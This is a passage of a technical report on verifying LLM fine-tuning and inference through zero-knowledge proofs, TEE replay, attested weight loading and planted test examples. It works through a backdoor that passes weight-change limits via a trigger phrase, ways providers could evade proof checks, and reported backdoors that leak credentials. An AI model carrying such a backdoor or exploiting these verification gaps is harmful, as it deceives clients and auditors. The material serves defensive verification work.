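If one of the secret values were 5, the left side would contain $1/(\beta+5)$, and the two sides would differ for almost every $\beta$.

### Proving the steps of a LoRA run

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined these techniques into what they describe as the first zero-knowledge system for LoRA fine-tuning of large language models. The system is now called VeriLoRA. For each training step, the provider commits to the values involved and proves that it ran the forward pass correctly through every layer, calculated the gradients correctly, and updated LoRA's added matrices accordingly. The verifier learns neither the base weights nor the added matrices.

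The proof covers only fine-tuning that adds LoRA matrices to a single weight matrix in each layer and updates them by plain gradient descent. AdamW also needs running averages, square roots and divisions, which would add to the proof.

Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, using a single training example each time. Generating the proof took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest of the 13-billion-parameter models. Training the smallest model on one example without a proof takes about 0.9 seconds, so proving takes roughly 137 times as long. Checking a proof took between 1.9 and 3.7 seconds. The developers measured these times themselves and have published their code, but there seems to be no independent replication.

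Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. According to the 2025 text, they cover all the relevant intermediate calculations, which the provider would have to commit to again at every step. A later version mentions only the model's weights. LoRA keeps the base weights frozen, so one commitment to them could serve the whole run.

If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving all 300,000 sample passes of the earlier example on a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $42,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating the commitments for every example would raise this to about 66,900 GPU-hours. Replaying every block of a LoRA job of that length in a TEE would take about 268 TEE-hours. The provider could instead commit to the added matrices after every step and prove a random 1% of the steps, which would take about 208 GPU-hours. This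 would remove the need for a trusted chip, but it would again have only a 1% chance of catching a single false step.

VeriLoRA also hides the training examples from the verifier. Liao and colleagues do not describe how a verifier would confirm that each batch came from a dataset fixed in advance. A client would have to add that check, for example by committing to its own examples and requiring the proof to use that commitment.

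*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes the choice of data in the proof. The provider either selects batches by a public rule that anyone can repeat, or hides which examples it picked and proves that it followed the rule. The proof also keeps a count of examples from each source. A contract could then limit the provider's own data to, say, 10% of the mixture, and the client could confirm that the provider kept to the limit without seeing that data.

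This system covers AdamW and combines the proofs of single steps into one proof for the whole run. Proving a step reportedly takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for 2,048 tokens and LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 16. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. A step in the example job has 16 examples of about 100 tokens each, or about 1,600 tokens, so proving all 18,750 steps would take roughly 88 to 163 hours.

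These figures are much better than VeriLoRA's, but they deserve caution. They too come from the developers, no independent replication is publicly known, and the preprint contains long passages on Wi-Fi sensing unrelated to fine-tuning. The design also assumes a public starting model, so it isn't meant to keep a proprietary base model secret.

Both systems prove a run in whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs normally train in bfloat16 or a similar format. If the provider trains in bfloat16 and then proves a whole-number version of the run, the two runs end with different weights, and the proof covers only the weights from the whole-number run. The provider therefore has to serve the model from the run it proved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that its approximations raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

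VeriLoRA's original name could be confused with that of *ZKLoRA* (2025), a different system that proves private LoRA matrices were applied correctly when a model answered a request. The proof doesn't cover how the matrices were trained.

### Proving that the weights changed only a little

A provider can avoid proving the training steps by proving something about the result. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, take the committed base weights $W_0$ and the committed final weights $W^*$ and prove a limit on the difference, $\Delta = W^* - W_0$. The client or a regulator can set one of three limits for each matrix:

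- Size: the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- Rank: $\Delta$ is a sum of at most $r$ matrices, in each of which every row is a multiple of the same row. LoRA with rank 8 always produces a change of rank 8 or less.
- Sparsity: at most $k$ entries of $\Delta$ differ from zero.

Consider a tiny model with two rows of weights. The first row gives a score for refusing a request and the second a score for complying:

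$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here are three possible changes to it:

$$\Delta_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0\\0.2&0.4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0\\0.2&0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Change | Size | Rank | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$, a LoRA update | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| $\Delta_2$, an update without LoRA | 0.32 | 2 | 4 |
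| $\Delta_3$, a backdoor | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

A rank limit of 1 rules out $\Delta_2$. To test this without revealing the matrices, the provider writes each change as a polynomial with one term per entry. For $\Delta_1$ this is $0.1+0.2Y+0.2X+0.4XY$, which factors into $(1+2X)(0.1+0.2Y)$. The polynomial for $\Delta_2$, $0.1+0.2Y+0.2X+0.1XY$, can't be factored this way. The provider commits to the factors, and the verifier checks at a random point that their product equals the polynomial. A provider that secretly started from another model would fail, because the difference between two separately trained models almost never has low rank.

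The backdoor satisfies every limit that the LoRA update satisfies. Suppose the third input is 0 in ordinary text and 10 when a rare phrase appears. For the input $(1,0,0)$, the model scores refusing at 2 and complying at 1, with or without $\Delta_3$. When the phrase changes the input to $(1,0,10)$, $\Delta_3$ raises the score for complying from 1 to 3, so the model complies. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and recommend testing its behaviour as well.

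The proofs also don't show whether the provider did the fine-tuning. If it returns the base model unchanged, $\Delta$ is zero and passes all three limits. This is a serious gap for the client in the earlier example, who paid for three epochs.

A provider that keeps LoRA's added matrices separate from the base weights doesn't need a rank proof, because the shape of the matrices limits the rank of the change as long as the base weights still match the published hash. If the provider instead merges the matrices into the base weights and rounds the result to bfloat16, the rounding slightly disturbs every entry. The difference between the merged and base weights then no longer has exactly low rank, so an honest provider could fail the rank test.

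### A weakness in the size test

Shang and colleagues' test of size has a more basic problem. The verifier gives every entry of $\Delta$ a random sign, adds the entries up, and repeats this 40 times with new signs. The change passes if every total is at most

$$\tau=\epsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$$

where $m$ is the number of totals and $\delta$ is the intended error rate. With their values, $m=40$ and $\delta=0.005$, the threshold is about $4.4\epsilon$. Suppose the provider changes a single weight by $4\epsilon$. The change is four times the permitted size, but every total is either $4\epsilon$ or $-4\epsilon$, so it always passes. This contradicts their theorem, under which a change that passes should, with these values, almost certainly be no larger than about $1.35\epsilon$.

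The reported test results don't fit the formula either. The test reportedly caught 498 of 500 changes of size $1.5\epsilon$, spread evenly over the matrix, but at a threshold of $4.4\epsilon$ it should catch only about 13% of them. A verifier could fix the single-weight problem by limiting the average of the squared totals instead, since that average estimates the squared size of the change. But until someone corrects the test and repeats the measurements, a client shouldn't rely on it. The problem doesn't affect the tests of rank and sparsity, which work differently.

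The largest real model in the experiments was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Proving the limits for 73 parts of the model took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. But the prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a secure version could take much longer. The experiment allowed the layers without LoRA matrices to change by up to 3.0, and they changed by 0.3 to 2.9. An ordinary LoRA run freezes those layers, so a client should require that they don't change.

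### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a system for proving facts about the initial training of the largest models. A regulator could use it to confirm, for instance, that a developer kept the total amount of computation below a legal threshold. It would work as follows:

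1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the starting weights, the data and a private description of the model and the training procedure.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of values in each layer. A device on the network cables, installed by the auditor, separately hashes the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its matrices. The developer repeats the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed values.

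Unlike VeriLoRA, this proof would cover the GPU's own bfloat16 arithmetic, including its rounding. This removes the mismatch between the training run and the run in the proof, but it makes each operation harder to prove. Proof systems turn a calculation into constraints, equations that the secret values must satisfy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition. A single matrix product in a model with 405 billion parameters would need about $5\times10^{13}$ constraints, more than current systems can handle. They therefore check 4,605 random entries of each matrix. The probability of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries would be about $10^{-20}$.

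The target overhead is 2% to 10% of the training cost. Most of this comes from making the GPUs deterministic, the only part that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured. It added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, with a larger increase for longer texts. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. They estimate that a complete proof of one step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. An auditor would ask for only a few such proofs. Ten of them and about 10,600 smaller checks would cost around $326,000 for a run with a budget of $100 million.

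Nobody has built the proof system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the system. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request from one of the proposal's authors, describes the experiments and prototypes as future work.

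*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tentatively prefers repeating the computation on isolated machines and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" in case they mature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gives some reason to expect progress, reporting that proofs of a model's answers have become much faster over the past two years.

The proposal doesn't cover fine-tuning, and extending it would not be straightforward. The device on the network cables is meant to stop the developer from inventing consistent records for a run that never took place, but a small fine-tuning job can fit on one machine, where there is no traffic between machines to observe. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a small edit. If the provider falsified the update of one weight in a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix, then even if the auditor picked the right step, checking 4,605 entries of that matrix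 would find the edit with a probability of about 0.0017%.

### Connecting a proof to the published hash

A zero-knowledge proof uses a commitment in a special mathematical form, but the provider may have published an ordinary SHA-256 hash of its base model. In that case, the client needs evidence that the commitment and the hash were computed from the same model.

The provider could prove in zero knowledge that both values come from the same weights. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte pieces, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 7,500 constraints per piece. A 16-gigabyte model has 250 million pieces, so the proof needs about $1.9\times10^{12}$ constraints. At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, this takes about 520 GPU-hours and costs a little over $1,000. The provider would need only one proof per base model, which every client could use.

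A signed statement from a TEE could connect the two values with much less computation, but the client would then have to trust the chip again. For new models, a provider could avoid the problem by publishing the special commitment instead of an ordinary hash.

### Planting test examples in the data

In 2024, before any of these proof systems for fine-tuning appeared, *vTune* introduced a test that clients can run without proofs or trusted hardware. The client adds a few strange examples to its training data, each pairing a rare phrase with a reply that an ordinary model would not give. These examples in effect plant a harmless backdoor in the client's own model. After training, the client sends the phrases to the tuned model and checks for the replies.

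The statistical evidence can be very strong. Suppose a model that never saw the examples would give each planted reply one time in a thousand. If the client sends ten phrases and gets at least five of the replies, the probability of this happening by chance is about

$$\binom{10}{5}\times 0.001^5\approx 2.5\times10^{-13}$$

The client can then be confident that the model behind the service learned from its data. This rules out a provider that did no training, or one that answers these requests with the untuned base model.

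Getting the planted replies from the model doesn't show that the provider used nothing else. The replies would still appear if the provider had added poisoned examples or used a cheaper base model. The provider might also have trained for one epoch instead of three, since a model can learn a few striking examples long before it has learned the rest of the data. A provider that recognized the planted examples could even train on those alone.

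A client could learn more by hiding, say, 40 different phrases throughout the file, each paired with its own reply. If the provider trained on a random half of the data, the model should fail to give about 20 of the replies. This works only if the model reliably learns a reply from very few copies, which the client would have to test on another model first.

### Comparing the methods

For a proprietary base model, only replay in a TEE, of these methods, has measured costs for full fine-tuning. A client that uses LoRA and doesn't want to trust a chip maker could ask for a VeriLoRA proof, if it will pay many times more for the audit than for the training. Planted examples are cheap enough to use alongside any of the other methods, and they work even when the provider refuses to cooperate. The example job in the table is the one with 300,000 sample passes.

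| Method | What a pass establishes | What the client has to trust | Cost | Largest model tested | Base weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE replay | The checked blocks follow from their recorded inputs, within a tolerance | The chip maker and the checking program | 11–36% more training time with SGD; about 505 TEE-hours to check all of the example job | 14 billion parameters | Yes |
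| VeriLoRA | The provider calculated each proved LoRA step correctly | The cryptography and the proof software | About 20,800 GPU-hours to prove all of the example job | 13 billion parameters, one example at a time | Yes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The whole LoRA run followed the stated program on committed data | The cryptography and the proof software | About 88–163 hours of proving for the example job | LoRA ranks 8 and 16, at 2,048 tokens | No, it assumes a public model |
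| Bounded-change proofs | The final weights differ from the base only within a set rank or number of entries; the size test is unreliable | The cryptography and its initial setup | 6.2 minutes in a simulated prototype | 124 million parameters | Yes |
| Proposal for the largest training runs | The sampled entries follow from the committed values | The cryptography, the proof software and the network device | Target of 2–10% of the training cost | No proof yet; overhead measured on 7 billion parameters | Yes, by design |
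| *vTune* | The model learned from the client's planted examples | That the provider did not single out those examples | A few extra examples and requests | Any hosted model, since it needs only prompts and answers | Yes |

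## Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

A fine-tuning audit ends with hashes of the final weights. In AFTUNE, these are the parameter hashes that the provider sent the client after the last group of training steps. If the audit covered every block, the client has good evidence that weights with those hashes came from the published base model, the client's data and the agreed settings. But the hashes only identify a stored file, so the provider can answer later requests with another model without invalidating the training records.

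Safety evaluators have the same problem, because the model they tested may not be the one the public gets. Solving it requires connecting the final hashes to the answers. The provider can record its calculations and have a TEE replay some of them, run the whole service on protected hardware that loads only weights matching those hashes, or attach a cryptographic proof to each answer.

### Replaying part of an answer

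Jin and colleagues use AFTUNE to audit inference in the same way as training, with two changes. The check covers only the forward pass, since the weights no longer change, and each request counts as one step. A 40-layer model split into groups of 4 layers therefore has ten blocks per request. As in training, the client picks a block after receiving the hashes of the recorded activations. The TEE then compares the hashes of the block's weights with the final hashes from the training audit before repeating the block's calculation.

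This comparison connects the answer to the audited run. A provider that answered with a cheaper model cannot honestly pass, because its recorded activations came from different weights. All ten blocks of that answer are false, so the client needs to check only one. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, checking one block in each of 29 random answers catches it about 95% of the time.

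Changing a single answer leaves less evidence. The provider could run the right model through layer 36 and falsify only the last group of layers, so one of that request's ten blocks would be false. A client that cares about a particular answer, such as the approval of a large payment, should check all ten of its blocks.

The TEE also has to confirm that the first activations came from the client's request and that the last ones lead to the words the client received. The second check is difficult if the model picks its words at random from the likely candidates, as in most chat services. Unless both sides fixed the random numbers beforehand, the provider can choose any plausible word and claim that it was picked at random.

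Replaying one block of a request should take seconds, judging from the training checks. Checking a block of 4 layers and 8 training steps took 77.5 seconds for Qwen3-14B, or just under 10 seconds per step of about 1,600 tokens, and the forward pass is roughly a third of that work.

Storage is the larger burden. In float32, the activations at Qwen3-14B's eleven edges take about 225 kilobytes per token. A service that handles a million tokens a day for one client would store about 225 gigabytes a day, plus the vocabulary scores if it keeps them. The provider can save space by keeping the activations at only some edges and recomputing the others when the client asks for a check.

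### Why bfloat16 leaves too much room

A GPU and a TEE produce slightly different results even when both run the same model correctly. Jin and colleagues compared recorded and recomputed activations in three number formats. The errors in bfloat16 were too large for a meaningful guarantee, while those in float32 were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could exploit the numerical error that occurs even in honest computation. They searched for the smallest changes to the activations that would alter a model's output, either to any different output or to one the attacker chose. Late layers needed the smallest changes, because a change there passes through fewer layers before reaching the output. In many configurations, a successful change was about as large as the honest bfloat16 error, or smaller, so a tolerance loose enough to accept honest providers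 would also accept the attack. In float32, even the smallest successful change was orders of magnitude larger than the honest error, so they set float32 as the minimum precision for checking answers.

This problem affects training less, because even in bfloat16 the weight changes that planted a backdoor were far larger than the honest error. A provider can therefore train in bfloat16 and pass a sound audit, but still be unable to offer a sound check of answers computed in bfloat16.

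Jin and colleagues add that the attack would be hard to carry out in a live service, because the provider would have to solve an optimization problem for each request while the client waits. They treat this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee. The obstacle is small if the client submits a batch of documents overnight or if the provider can predict the request.

Many services run in bfloat16 or lower precision to save memory and time. Moving a 14-billion-parameter model to float32 increases the size of its weights from 28 to 56 gigabytes and slows the arithmetic. The TEE can still match the hashes from a bfloat16 training run by converting the weights back to bfloat16. A client could pay for float32 only on important requests, but the provider would then know which answers are subject to the strict check.

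Replay probably works less well for services that round activations to eight bits. Neighbouring numbers differ by up to 0.8% in bfloat16 and by up to 12.5% in a common eight-bit format, so a tiny difference that changes how a number is rounded has a much larger effect. Jin and colleagues did not test such formats. Replay at low precision should still catch a provider that answers with an unrelated cheap model, whose activations would be far from the right ones. It can't rule out a small, deliberate change to one answer, and a compressed copy of the same model might also be close enough to pass.

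Comparing results exactly would remove the tolerance. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* claims that common serving software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek-V4's software does so even when the number of requests it processes together changes. But AFTUNE's TEE runs on a CPU, which rounds differently from a GPU, so an exact replay would need a GPU with its own TEE.

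### Loading only the committed weights

If the provider has such GPUs, it can run the whole service inside the protected hardware, and the client no longer needs to check individual calculations. Remote attestation shows which software started. It doesn't normally cover the weights, because the hardware measures the machine at launch and the serving software reads the weights from disk later. Modelwrap, the open-source tool that Tinfoil built for its own hosting service, extends the attestation to the weights as follows:

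1. Modelwrap packs the model files into a read-only disk image, cuts the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them.
2. The operator puts the root of the tree on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the Linux operating system reads when it starts.
3. At launch, the hardware measures the software together with this line and signs the result. A different root would give a different measurement.
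4. Whenever the serving software reads part of the weights, a component of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the values don't match, the software gets an error instead of the data.
5. The client compares the signed measurement with the one it expects for this software and this root.

The signed report covers weights that the machine hasn't read yet, because it shows that the machine can read only those weights. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. Tinfoil prefers it to a one-time signature check because the machine's operator could swap the files on the disk after that check.

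Each node of the tree has 128 children, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes fill one block. A 28-gigabyte model has about 6.8 million blocks, so its tree has four levels of hashes and takes up about 220 megabytes. This is 0.8% of the model's size, the same share that Tinfoil measured for its images.

Tinfoil, which sells the service, reports that preparing a 554-gigabyte model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and that loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks than without. Loading usually happens once, when the server starts, and the checks don't slow down the answers afterwards. The code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

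The method also works for secret weights. A company that has fine-tuned a model can build the image itself, and its users then see the same root in every report without seeing the weights. To hide the weights from Tinfoil too, the company can encrypt the disk and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

Unlike replay, attested loading covers every answer a client receives and has no tolerance to exploit. It works equally well for float32 and eight-bit models. The client has to make sure that its connection ends inside the attested machine, or the operator could pass the requests to another one.

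The client also has to know what the measured software does. Tinfoil uses unmodified vLLM, a public program for serving language models. If a provider keeps its serving software secret, the report shows only that a program with a certain hash has started, so someone both sides trust has to inspect the program.

Attested loading also needs protected hardware for the whole running model, whereas AFTUNE can work with an ordinary processor and 16 gigabytes of protected memory. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving a model's answers, Song (2026) objects that attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and excludes other AI chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Attestation also leaves the client dependent on the chip maker, whose hardware may have flaws.

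### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof of an answer would remove that dependence. In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons a user might need one: a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, and an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

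The provider first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. It then publishes a commitment to the converted weights. After answering a request, it generates a proof that the committed model produces that output from the preceding text. The client can check this with only the commitment, the text and the proof. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

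Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, from a version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parts, and it uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures:

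| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, then valid for roughly 16 million requests |
| Download for the client | 6.5 MB for the commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

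At 110 tokens per second, proving a 1,024-token request takes about 9 seconds and costs about half a cent at $2 per GPU-hour. The prover handles 24 requests together, so the proofs arrive nearly four minutes after it starts. The comparison with vLLM covers prompt processing, which GPUs do faster per token than writing answers, so the overhead would probably be lower compared with a service that mostly writes long answers.

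FlashProve is still much faster than earlier systems. One of these, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about 9 seconds.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. It supports only mixture-of-experts models, so it could not serve Qwen3-14B, whose layers use all their weights for every token. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address.

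The chosen policy determines what a FlashProve proof covers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, explains that FlashProve's default policy checks one token, the model's top choice after the 1,024-token window. Such a proof does not show where the rest of the text came from. Another policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither policy checks the random sampling of tokens, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

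Anthropic's team proved the security of the protocol in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

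### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve proves the output of an integer model, but the provider normally serves a floating-point one. Solberg cites Anthropic's tests on two sets of text, in which the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in the other.

Disagreement at a few per cent of positions is enough to make whole answers differ. A language model generates each word from the ones before it, so one different word affects everything that follows. If the models disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would agree on all of a 100-token reply about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point serving. None of them matched the integer model's top choice at every position,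 although nobody had substituted a model.

One solution is to serve the integer model itself. The proof then covers exactly what the client receives, but the integer model differs slightly from the one that came out of training, so the client should run its held-out test examples on the integer version before accepting it.

The other solution is FlashProve's looser policy, which lets the reply deviate from the model's top choices. This allows for rounding differences, but it can also let replies from similar models pass. The most likely substitute for a fine-tuned model is its own base model, and the two will rank many of the same words highly in ordinary sentences. The client should therefore test whether the base model's replies fail the looser policy before relying on it.

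Solberg takes the first route. Sable defines an integer version of the model, specifying every rounding step, and requires the provider to serve that version. The proof covers the whole reply, including where the model stopped. It also covers random word choice, because the random numbers come from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. Once a reply is complete, the prover can run the prompt and the reply through the model together, so it has to prove only one pass.

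On one GPU, Sable proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The longest sequence, 16,384 tokens, took 398 seconds. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own integer serving software. The 4,096-token proof is 134.8 mebibytes, about seven times as large as FlashProve's, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

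The integer model's top choice matched the bfloat16 model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results suggest that an integer model can be nearly as capable as the original even though it often words its answers differently. However, the results come from the system's developer, and the effect on a client's specialised task could differ.

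Sable isn't zero-knowledge, which rules it out for a proprietary model in its present form. Every proof reveals some of the encoded weights. The largest columns hold $2^{23}$ weights, encoded as $2^{24}$ values in such a way that any half of them is enough to recover the rest. The encoded values form $2^{22}$ groups of four, and each proof opens 153 random groups. After $T$ proofs, someone who has kept them all holds a fraction of about

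$$1-e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of the encoded values. This reaches one half at $T = 2^{22}\ln 2/153$, or about 19,000 proofs. A service that proved 1,000 answers a day would give away its model in under three weeks.

The provider could send the proofs to a TEE and have the TEE report only whether they pass. A TEE has enough memory for this, but the client would again have to trust the chip. Unlike AFTUNE's replay, this would check every layer, with no tolerance.

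### Proving floating-point answers

Despite its name, FlashProve-Next comes from an independent researcher, Song, and not from Anthropic. Song wants to leave the service as it is, in bfloat16 or an eight-bit format, and prove what actually ran. Song objects to integer models partly for reasons of secrecy. If a floating-point service strays too far from the integer model on some answer, even an honest provider can't produce a proof for it. Whether a proof is possible depends on hidden activations, so a client who watches for missing proofs could learn something about the weights.

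The serving software runs unchanged while a recorder copies the values that pass between small blocks of the calculation. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record, and the commitment determines which blocks the provider must prove. For each block, the proof shows that the recorded output lies within a permitted distance of the correct result for the recorded input. The rounding rules of each operation determine that distance. As in AFTUNE, every block starts from recorded values, so errors don't build up over many layers. In tests on five models, about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other calculations produced no false alarms.

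If the sample is derived from the provider's own commitment, a dishonest provider can keep changing its record until the sample misses the false work. Song takes enough samples to make this very unlikely to work. If half of the work is false, 105 random picks all miss it with probability $2^{-105}$, so a provider that tried $2^{64}$ versions of its record would succeed with probability about $2^{-41}$. The design takes 105 picks from each of three pools, or 315 in total.

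These numbers depend on the threshold of one half, and the system gives no guarantee below it. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer, or replace just under half of the words in every answer, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

Song defends the default threshold by arguing that the usual ways to save money falsify nearly all of the output. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of that answer false. Mixing two models word by word would stay under the threshold, but the provider would have to keep both in memory and would save at most half of the cost. This argument is reasonable for a provider that wants to cut costs, but the threshold doesn't protect against someone who wants to change one answer. Altering a single word in a 500-word reply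 changes 0.2% of it, far below even the strictest threshold Song considers, and the preprint lists such tampering as out of scope.

Some ways of saving computation also go undetected. Attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones, can skip earlier words that have little influence without changing the result by more than the rounding error. In Song's measurements, this saved 12–15% of the computation for texts of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value per calculation reduced the savings to 6–8% and 19–37%.

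Another trick sets the model's internal values for the prompt to zero after an early layer, leaving the remaining layers almost nothing to compute. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading the prompt in an 80-layer model, while the proof system might count only about 4% of the work as false. Song calls the trick exotic because it exists only to fool the proof system, but a provider that wanted to cheat would study the proof system first. The effect on answer quality is unknown, and a client might notice it.

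The evidence for the system as a whole is still limited. The main timed proof is for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and took 450 seconds of GPU time. It used 153 samples with a seed from outside the provider. This setting gives a weaker guarantee than the one with 315 samples. Song has not yet proved that this faster version of the prover hides the weights. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved only one part of the scheme and used public weights.

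### From the final hash to each method

AFTUNE's replay can use the final hashes from the training audit directly. Every other method checks answers against its own commitment, so the client needs evidence that the provider built that commitment from the audited weights. Otherwise, a provider could fine-tune one model honestly, commit to another, and pass both the training audit and the check on answers.

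| Method | Value that the client checks answers against | How to connect it to the final hashes | When to repeat this |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE replay | The hashes of each layer's final weights | No extra step | Never for the same weights |
| Modelwrap | The root of the disk image | A TEE reads the image once, checks every tensor against the final hashes and signs the root | For each new tuned version |
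| FlashProve | A hiding commitment to the integer weights | A TEE or a proof covers the conversion to integers and the commitment | For each new version, and after about 16 million requests |
| Sable | A Merkle root over the encoded integer weights | A TEE checks the final weights, converts them and recomputes the root | For each new version |
| FlashProve-Next | A commitment to the deployed weights, number formats and settings | A TEE or a proof shows that the committed weights match the final hashes | For each new version or change of settings |

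These systems were not designed to work together, so the connecting steps in the table are untested proposals. Most of these steps resemble the signed TEE statement for a published base model. A provider that serves an eight-bit copy of audited bfloat16 weights needs a similar statement even for replay, and the TEE has to repeat the agreed rounding before it signs the copy's hashes.

LoRA reduces this work because the base weights don't change. The provider can connect the published base model to its serving commitment once for all clients, and after that, only each client's small matrices need a separate check. Modelwrap fixes the root when the machine starts, but a server that shares one base model among hundreds of clients loads their matrices as requests arrive. To handle this well, the serving software would also have to hash each client's matrices as they load and report the hash to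 that client.

With FlashProve-Next, a client should ask the provider to merge the LoRA matrices into the base weights before committing to them. At rank 8, the added matrices for a 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix need only 0.3% as many multiplications as the matrix itself. If the provider keeps them separate and leaves them out, only a tiny part of the computation is directly false. Song's system also counts as false any calculation that uses the result up to three steps later, which would raise that share. If the matrices are merged, the client doesn't have to rely on this rule.

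A client that chose proofs to avoid trusting a chip may not want to trust one for the connecting statement either. The provider would then need a zero-knowledge proof like the one that connects a base model's SHA-256 hash to its commitment. At the same assumed speed, generating this proof for a 28-gigabyte model would take about 900 GPU-hours, or $1,800. Because a fully fine-tuned model belongs to one client, that client would bear the whole cost.

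AFTUNE uses BLAKE3 by default, which might greatly reduce the computation this requires. Solberg built a way to prove BLAKE3 inside Sable's proof system and measured 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte step. Hashing a 28-gigabyte model takes about 440 million such steps, so the proof would take roughly 20 minutes. This figure leaves out the time needed to commit to the data and to hide the weights, which Sable can't yet do. The conversion to integers would also need a proof.

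## What a clean audit does not show

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a proprietary model to answer customers and look up their accounts. It replays every block of the training run, so it can't have missed a false block, and later checks every answer. If all the checks pass, the bank has good evidence that its model came from the base model whose hash was published, its own data and the agreed settings. But the model could still leak account details, because the base model or the data may have been bad from the start. The checks also don't cover everything that shapes an answer, and they rely on hardware that the provider may be able to tamper with.

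### Flaws older than the hash

An early hash helps protect a client from a backdoor made for that client, but not from a flaw that was already in the weights. The provider may not know about the flaw. If it built its base model on an open-weight model that someone had tampered with, it would publish a correct hash of the tampered weights and pass every audit.

Planting a backdoor of this kind takes few resources. According to Help Net Security, researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a different backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would be about 2.8 million parameters in a model with 14 billion.

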